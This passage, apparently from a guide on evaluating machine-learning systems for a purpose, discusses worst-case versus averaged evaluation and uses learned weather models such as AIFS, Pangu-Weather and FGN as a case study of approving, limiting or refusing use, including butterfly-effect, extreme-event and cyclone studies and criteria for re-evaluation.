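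The evaluator could instead minimise the largest extra cost that any clinic could face. This favours A whatever the shares are, because its largest extra cost is 55 and B's is 265. Using the worst case is helpful when nobody knows how common each purpose is, or when nobody should have to bear a large loss for the others' benefit. However, a single extreme purpose can decide the verdict, so if the evaluator includes a far-fetched one, no available system may pass.

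Researchers face the same choice when they train systems. Grimm and colleagues add up a model's errors over all the chosen policies and value functions, whereas an earlier method by Amir-massoud Farahmand and others minimises the error for the value function in the set with the largest error. Some methods for training omnipredictors also look for the loss on which the predictor currently does worst and correct that first.

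The evaluator can also give a separate verdict for each purpose instead of combining the results. In this example, clinics with r = 4 would choose B and those with r = 20 would choose A, with no extra loss to either group. Decision calibration formalizes this approach by requiring predictions to be reliable for the decisions of a specified group of users, rather than for everyone. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) shows that each of these users then has low swap regret, within a limit that grows with the number of available actions. This means that none of them would do noticeably better by acting on the priorities of another user in the group.

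A list of uses seems the best choice when the uses are few and the supplier can control them, since the system then has to be accurate only where someone needs it to be. A list is much less useful for a product that anyone can use for anything. For such a product, the evaluator could apply a worst-case limit to the purposes where an error could do serious harm and average over the rest. A chatbot's good translations can reasonably make up for its poor birthday poems, but not for wrong advice on drug doses.

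## Approving, limiting or refusing use: the case of learned weather forecasts

After stating the purpose, tracing the errors, testing the system and setting the bar, the evaluator has to give a verdict. There are more options than yes and no:

| Verdict | Evidence that supports it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The system meets the bar in a large direct test that covers all the intended uses | Any failure that the test missed reaches users with nothing to stop it |
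| Approve for named uses | The system meets the bar in some uses, and nobody has shown that it does in others | People elsewhere go without it, and someone has to enforce the limit |
| Approve with a check or fallback | The system fails too often alone, but the system and its check together meet the bar | Staff time or a second system, and some delay |
| Withhold judgement | The results fit both meeting and missing the bar, and a feasible test could settle it | The cost of the test, plus any harm done while people wait |
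| Refuse | The system misses the bar even with the best available safeguards | Users lose whatever good it would have done |

An evaluator who withholds judgement is in effect refusing the system for now if nobody uses it yet, or approving it for now if people already do. The evaluator should therefore say what use is allowed in the meantime and which result would end the wait.

### Limits that someone can check

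A limit on use works only if someone can tell when a user is about to cross it. A clinic can easily obey a rule against using retina software on people under 40, because it knows its patients' ages. A rule against using a weather model for storms stronger than any in its training data is much harder to follow, because forecasters run the model to find out how strong a storm will be. If the model underestimates such a storm, it will forecast an ordinary one, and nobody will realise that the rule applies.

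A good limit therefore refers to something people can observe before they rely on the output, such as a patient's age or a file's format. If there is no such thing, the fallback has to run all the time, because nobody knows when to switch it on.

### Fit components and tolerant systems

In safety-critical uses, a learned system is usually one component of a larger system. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey of ways to show that machine learning is safe enough for its use, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) ask for evidence that components are "fit for purpose and adequately integrated into their systems". A component can meet one of these requirements without the other. The network that looks for No Entry signs is allowed to miss one image in ten because the rest of the warning system tolerates such misses. A more accurate network could still do harm if the warnings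 reached the pilot too late.

Weather forecasting offers a good example of tolerating a faulty component, in this case a physics-based model. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examined an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the set. A standard statistical correction reduced this to 9–16%, but the corrected forecasts implied about 39% more records than occurred.

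Approval of a forecast model with its correction doesn't extend to the model alone. A user who downloads the raw forecasts and skips the correction is using a different system, which needs to be judged separately.

### A learned model in daily use

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a learned model called AIFS operationally since February 2025, alongside its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). A physics-based model calculates the weather from equations for the motion of air, heat and moisture. A learned model has a neural network N that takes the state of the atmosphere, x, and returns the state a short time later:

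x(t + Δt) = N(x(t)).

AIFS moves forward six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. According to *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of learned models during the South Asian monsoon, AIFS's developers first trained it on ERA5 data for 1979–2018. ERA5 is a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The developers then trained AIFS further on ECMWF's operational analyses, the estimates of current weather from which IFS forecasts start. AIFS forecasts start from these analyses too, so AIFS can't simply replace the physics-based system.

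*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS is 12 to 24 hours ahead of IFS in medium-range skill, so its six-day forecast is about as good as an IFS forecast for five to five and a half days. The scores cover the Northern Hemisphere for all of 2023. For daily rainfall, the gain was about a day.

The advantage doesn't hold everywhere. *AIFS* (2024), which describes the original version, found it worse than IFS one day ahead when judged against ECMWF's analyses. The result can also depend on the reference used. For temperatures about 16 kilometres up, AIFS looked worse than IFS against the analyses but better against weather balloon measurements. The analyses depend partly on IFS, which may favour IFS in the comparison, so an evaluator should also compare forecasts with direct observations.

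### A fault that doesn't reach the forecast

Tiny errors in a forecast's starting conditions grow very quickly around thunderstorms, then spread to larger scales and ruin the forecast after about two weeks, however good the starting data were. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) found that an early learned model did not reproduce this butterfly effect.

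They compared Pangu-Weather, a neural network, with ICON, a physics-based model. They ran each one several times from slightly different starting conditions and measured how far the winds spread apart:

DKE = var(u) + var(v),

where u and v are the two horizontal components of the wind and the variance is taken across the runs. In one experiment, the starting differences were as large as the uncertainty in today's weather analyses. In the other, they were a thousand times smaller.

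With the tiny starting differences, Pangu-Weather's DKE grew only about threefold in three days and was then five orders of magnitude too small. Someone who trusted the model would conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. With starting differences of today's size, its DKE after three days was about half ICON's, with a similar pattern. The two models' wind forecasts were about equally accurate, with errors of 4.6 to 4.9 metres per second.

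In Box's terms, the internal error is very large, but almost none of it is transmitted to today's forecasts. Selz and Craig estimate that fast error growth would dominate only if uncertainty in the starting conditions fell to 10–20% of its present level.

That study is now out of date because it tested a single first-generation model. A follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026), tested six models, including Pangu-Weather, larger and newer networks, and NeuralGCM, a hybrid that calculates large-scale motion from physics. None reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early error growth, but it came from numerical noise. In two models, the noise disappeared when the researchers ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

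*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found more favourable results in four models built to produce ensembles, including AIFS-ENS, the ensemble version of AIFS. Errors in these models spread to larger scales broadly as they should. Selz and Craig tested more than this, so the two results don't clearly conflict, and it is uncertain whether AIFS-ENS has the original fault.

### Why a repair might make forecasts worse

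*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small and fast processes. A network trained on such data learns the average influence of thunderstorms on large weather systems without representing the storms, so it doesn't reproduce their rapid error growth.

The version of Pangu-Weather with 24-hour time steps makes useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead. In the version with one-hour steps, small errors grow in a way closer to that seen in ICON, but forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. The one-hour version also needs 24 times as many steps, so the errors it makes at each step can build up more. This comparison therefore doesn't establish why its useful range is shorter.

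Hassanzadeh and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a simpler experiment. They used a set of equations in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones, a rough imitation of weather systems and smaller-scale processes. They trained 12 networks with the same design and the same measure of error, changing only how much detail the data contained. In networks given all the variables in full detail, small differences grew much as they do in the butterfly effect. But these networks forecast the slow variables about seven times less accurately than networks given only those variables at wide intervals.

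The researchers also trained networks to run the weather backwards. Friction and other losses should make this practically impossible, because small errors grow rapidly when the equations run in reverse. One network still gave useful results 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the forward version. Physicists have reason to object that the network has learned an atmosphere more reversible than the real one, but this gives forecasters no reason to object.

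### Balance, mass and energy

Learned models have other physical faults. In *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023), Bonavita found that Pangu-Weather's forecasts became smoother the further ahead they went and misrepresented geostrophic balance. In this balance, the force from pressure differences and the effect of the Earth's rotation nearly cancel, which makes large-scale winds blow along lines of equal pressure.

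This was also an early study of one model, and later results are mixed. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) found that Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, another learned model, matched the reference data on geostrophic balance. The two studies may differ because they measured the balance differently. But both models failed to conserve the atmosphere's total mass and energy, whereas NeuralGCM came much closer.

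The largest reported drift in total energy for five-day forecasts is about 0.014% a day. Over a ten-day forecast, that adds up to 0.14%, which a user is unlikely to notice. Over a year at the same rate, the model would lose about 5% of the atmosphere's energy, which would make it useless for simulating the climate.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

These faults don't directly show how a model will handle a storm unlike any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this experimentally in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example.

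A model can't be tested on storms that haven't happened yet, so researchers withheld past storms from the training data of a learned model called FourCastNet. They trained five versions on weather from 1979 to 2015. One was trained on all the data, and another on data with no tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above anywhere in the world. Others were trained without the strong cyclones from only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific. The researchers then tested the versions on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the strongest category.

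The model could not forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training data, according to envfluids, the research group's website. But it showed promise in applying what it had learned from strong storms in one region to storms in another. A forecaster should therefore check whether the training data contain a comparable storm from any region, not just the one being forecast.

All the versions were about equally accurate for global weather, so the usual scores couldn't show which one had been trained without strong cyclones. The experiment comes close to isolating the cause because the versions differed mainly in the storms in their training data. However, it tested only one kind of network, and an early one.

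There is good evidence on how newer models forecast strong cyclones, but not unprecedented ones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three ensemble models on 178 cyclones. They could compare tracks for 41 storms from 2025, and in about 90% of these a model called FGN gave the storm's true position a higher probability than the IFS ensemble did. The score counts only forecasts that contain the storm, but FGN's runs also contained it more often (79% of the time, against 66% for the IFS ensemble).

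FGN was less successful with wind strength. Though a much better model, it still had one form of the old fault, making peak winds too weak over the first several days. GenCast, another learned ensemble model, did the same, while the average error of the IFS ensemble stayed below 10%. The spread of FGN's forecasts was also a poor guide to its uncertainty.

Good overall accuracy in tracking typhoons can also hide failures. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models in general but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

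### The dispute about record-breaking weather

Two large studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other about record-breaking weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind at some place went beyond its 1979–2017 record for that month. They found about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records, although a single heatwave can account for many of the heat records.

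In a comparison of three learned models with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, the learned models were mostly better in ordinary conditions. For record-breaking events, HRES was better at almost every lead time, and the learned models fell further short the more an event exceeded the old record. They also predicted too few records, so their output is a poor guide to when forecasters shouldn't trust it.

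Wessel and colleagues object that the comparison isn't like for like. Training to minimise squared error makes a network output the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES forecasts one possible outcome. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 35 or 41 degrees and the record is 40. The network forecasts 38 and so never predicts a record, whereas a single physics-based run forecasts 41, and therefore a record, half the time.

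The objection explains why the learned models predicted too few records, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on them. On days that reach 41 degrees, the network is always 3 degrees out. A run that picks between the two values at random is right half the time and 6 degrees out the other half, which gives a larger root-mean-square error of 4.2 degrees. HRES must therefore have had another advantage, such as more information about the coming extreme or a tendency to forecast higher values. Zhang and colleagues had also checked cases in which the forecast, not the observation, passed the record, and HRES still did better.

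For a warning service, comparing ensembles is more useful, and Wessel and colleagues found that the learned models did clearly better. They tested FGN and GenCast on heat over land in 2022. For three-day forecasts of whether a record would be broken, FGN's Brier score was 24% better than the IFS ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Only 9–17% of records were hotter than every FGN forecast, compared with 39–45% for IFS. The statistical correction closed the gap for IFS on this last measure but not on the Brier score.

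These results cover one kind of extreme in one year, so they don't show that the new models can forecast a record storm. But they make it hard to defend a general rule against using learned models for record heat, even though the earlier study seemed to support such a rule.

### Daily forecasts

The evidence supports approving AIFS for daily medium-range forecasts. The decisive evidence is its record against IFS on the same kind of forecasts that users will rely on. Even if AIFS lacks the butterfly effect, that doesn't count against it, because Selz and Craig see no sign that this fault harms medium-range forecasts. They do suspect that fast error growth may matter in some rare situations, such as heavy thunderstorms over a continent. ECMWF could check this by scoring those days separately.

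The approval should have two limits that are easy to check. Forecasters should prefer IFS for the first day unless a test of the current AIFS version shows that the early weakness has gone. AIFS should also start from the kind of analyses it was trained on, since the published scores are for forecasts started that way.

### Warnings of unprecedented storms

For these warnings, a learned model is acceptable only with a physics-based ensemble running beside it. Its track forecasts are good enough to be worth using, but it should not be the only source for a storm's strength. The decisive evidence is the experiment with the missing cyclones and the weak winds in the newer models. None of those tests included AIFS, so the evidence for AIFS is indirect. Sebastian Engelke, one of Zhang's co-authors, says in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based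 models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. Given the new results, that looks too strong for heat but still seems right for storms.

The fallback has to run for every forecast, because the learned model may not show that a storm is exceptional. This takes a lot of computing. In the 2023 butterfly study, each ICON experiment at a resolution like Pangu-Weather's took about 180 times as much as Pangu-Weather did.

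A service could issue a warning whenever either ensemble shows a dangerous storm. To illustrate the benefit with the heat figures, suppose one ensemble misses 13% of records and the other 42%. If the misses were independent, both ensembles would miss the same record about 5% of the time. But both start from the same analysis, so they are likely to miss some of the same events, and the share missed by both could be as high as 13%. Warning on either signal also produces more false alarms, so the choice depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss.

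Another option is to correct the learned model's output. *3DTCR* (2026) describes a second network that restores detailed structure and stronger winds to cyclones from a learned global model. Its developers trained it only on storms in the western North Pacific. When they tried it on Hurricane Milton in the Atlantic, it strengthened the winds, but the developers had no detailed reference to check the new winds against. A forecasting service in the Atlantic should therefore withhold judgement on this correction.

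Repeating the experiment that left strong cyclones out of the training data, this time on a modern ensemble model, could change the verdict. If a version trained without them still forecast Category 5 winds correctly, the main reason for the fallback would be gone.

### Studies of how the atmosphere works

A researcher who wants to know how far ahead weather is predictable in principle should not rely on the learned models tested so far. That research is about the butterfly effect, which these models don't reproduce correctly, so their error directly affects the answer. Selz and Craig found that ICON implied a limit of 12 to 13 days, while several learned models implied no limit. The other learned models' results depended on the processor used, so they can't support a conclusion about the atmosphere either.

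Other research uses deserve a less severe verdict. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used a weather model to search for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They found changes that sent the storm towards the US East Coast, much like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. The search requires a differentiable model, which lets a computer calculate how each starting value affects the result, and neural networks are differentiable.

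A planner could use such a storm as a candidate for a disaster exercise, but someone should run the altered starting conditions through a physics-based model before treating the storm as physically possible. The evaluator can therefore approve learned models for finding candidates, as long as each candidate is checked with a physics-based model.

### When to evaluate again

All these verdicts depend on conditions that can change. Ashmore and colleagues count monitoring and updating a learned component as part of deployment, along with connecting it to the rest of the system. Daily weather forecasts are unusually easy to monitor because the outcome is known within days.

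Suppose five-day AIFS forecasts are badly wrong on 5% of days, and ECMWF investigates whenever there are at least 10 bad days in 100. If days were independent and the true rate stayed at 5%, this rule would trigger an investigation about 3% of the time. If the true rate doubled to 10%, it would trigger one about 55% of the time. In practice bad days come in runs, because difficult weather can last a week or more, so the rule would be less reliable than this. Scoring IFS on the same days helps, because if both models get worse, the likely cause is difficult weather or poor starting data.

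A new version of the model should lead to a new evaluation before any scores fall. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, report that training methods, the measure of error and the variety of the data matter at least as much as a network's design. Evaluators should therefore treat a retrained AIFS as a different system, even if its design is the same. A new method of producing the starting analyses should also lead to a new evaluation, because it changes the model's inputs. If the new analyses are much more accurate, the butterfly fault could begin to affect forecasts. ECMWF should test for this well before the starting uncertainty falls to a fifth of its present level.

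The climate is also becoming less like the training data. ECMWF could count how often observed temperatures and winds go beyond the most extreme values in those data, and repeat the tests on extremes when the count rises sharply.

A change in how users rely on a forecast is harder to notice. Suppose a small national weather service stops paying for physics-based forecasts and issues its storm warnings from AIFS alone. The service would lose its fallback even though AIFS itself had not changed. ECMWF would not see this in its scores, so it would have to ask its users regularly what else they consult.

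Developers can extend a system's purpose themselves. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes versions that also forecast waves, sea ice and the surface of the ocean. The error in wave height was about 10% lower than in ECMWF's operational wave system. That is promising for a shipping company, but an average over ordinary seas doesn't show how well the model forecasts the highest waves, which matter most to a ship's captain. The new use needs its own statement of purpose and tests, whatever the law requires when a purpose changes.

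Waiting for a failure rate to rise doesn't work for rare events. If a region has two major storms a year, collecting 100 of them takes 50 years. For storm warnings, one serious miss should therefore be enough to start a new evaluation, as should a near miss in which only the physics-based ensemble showed the danger.
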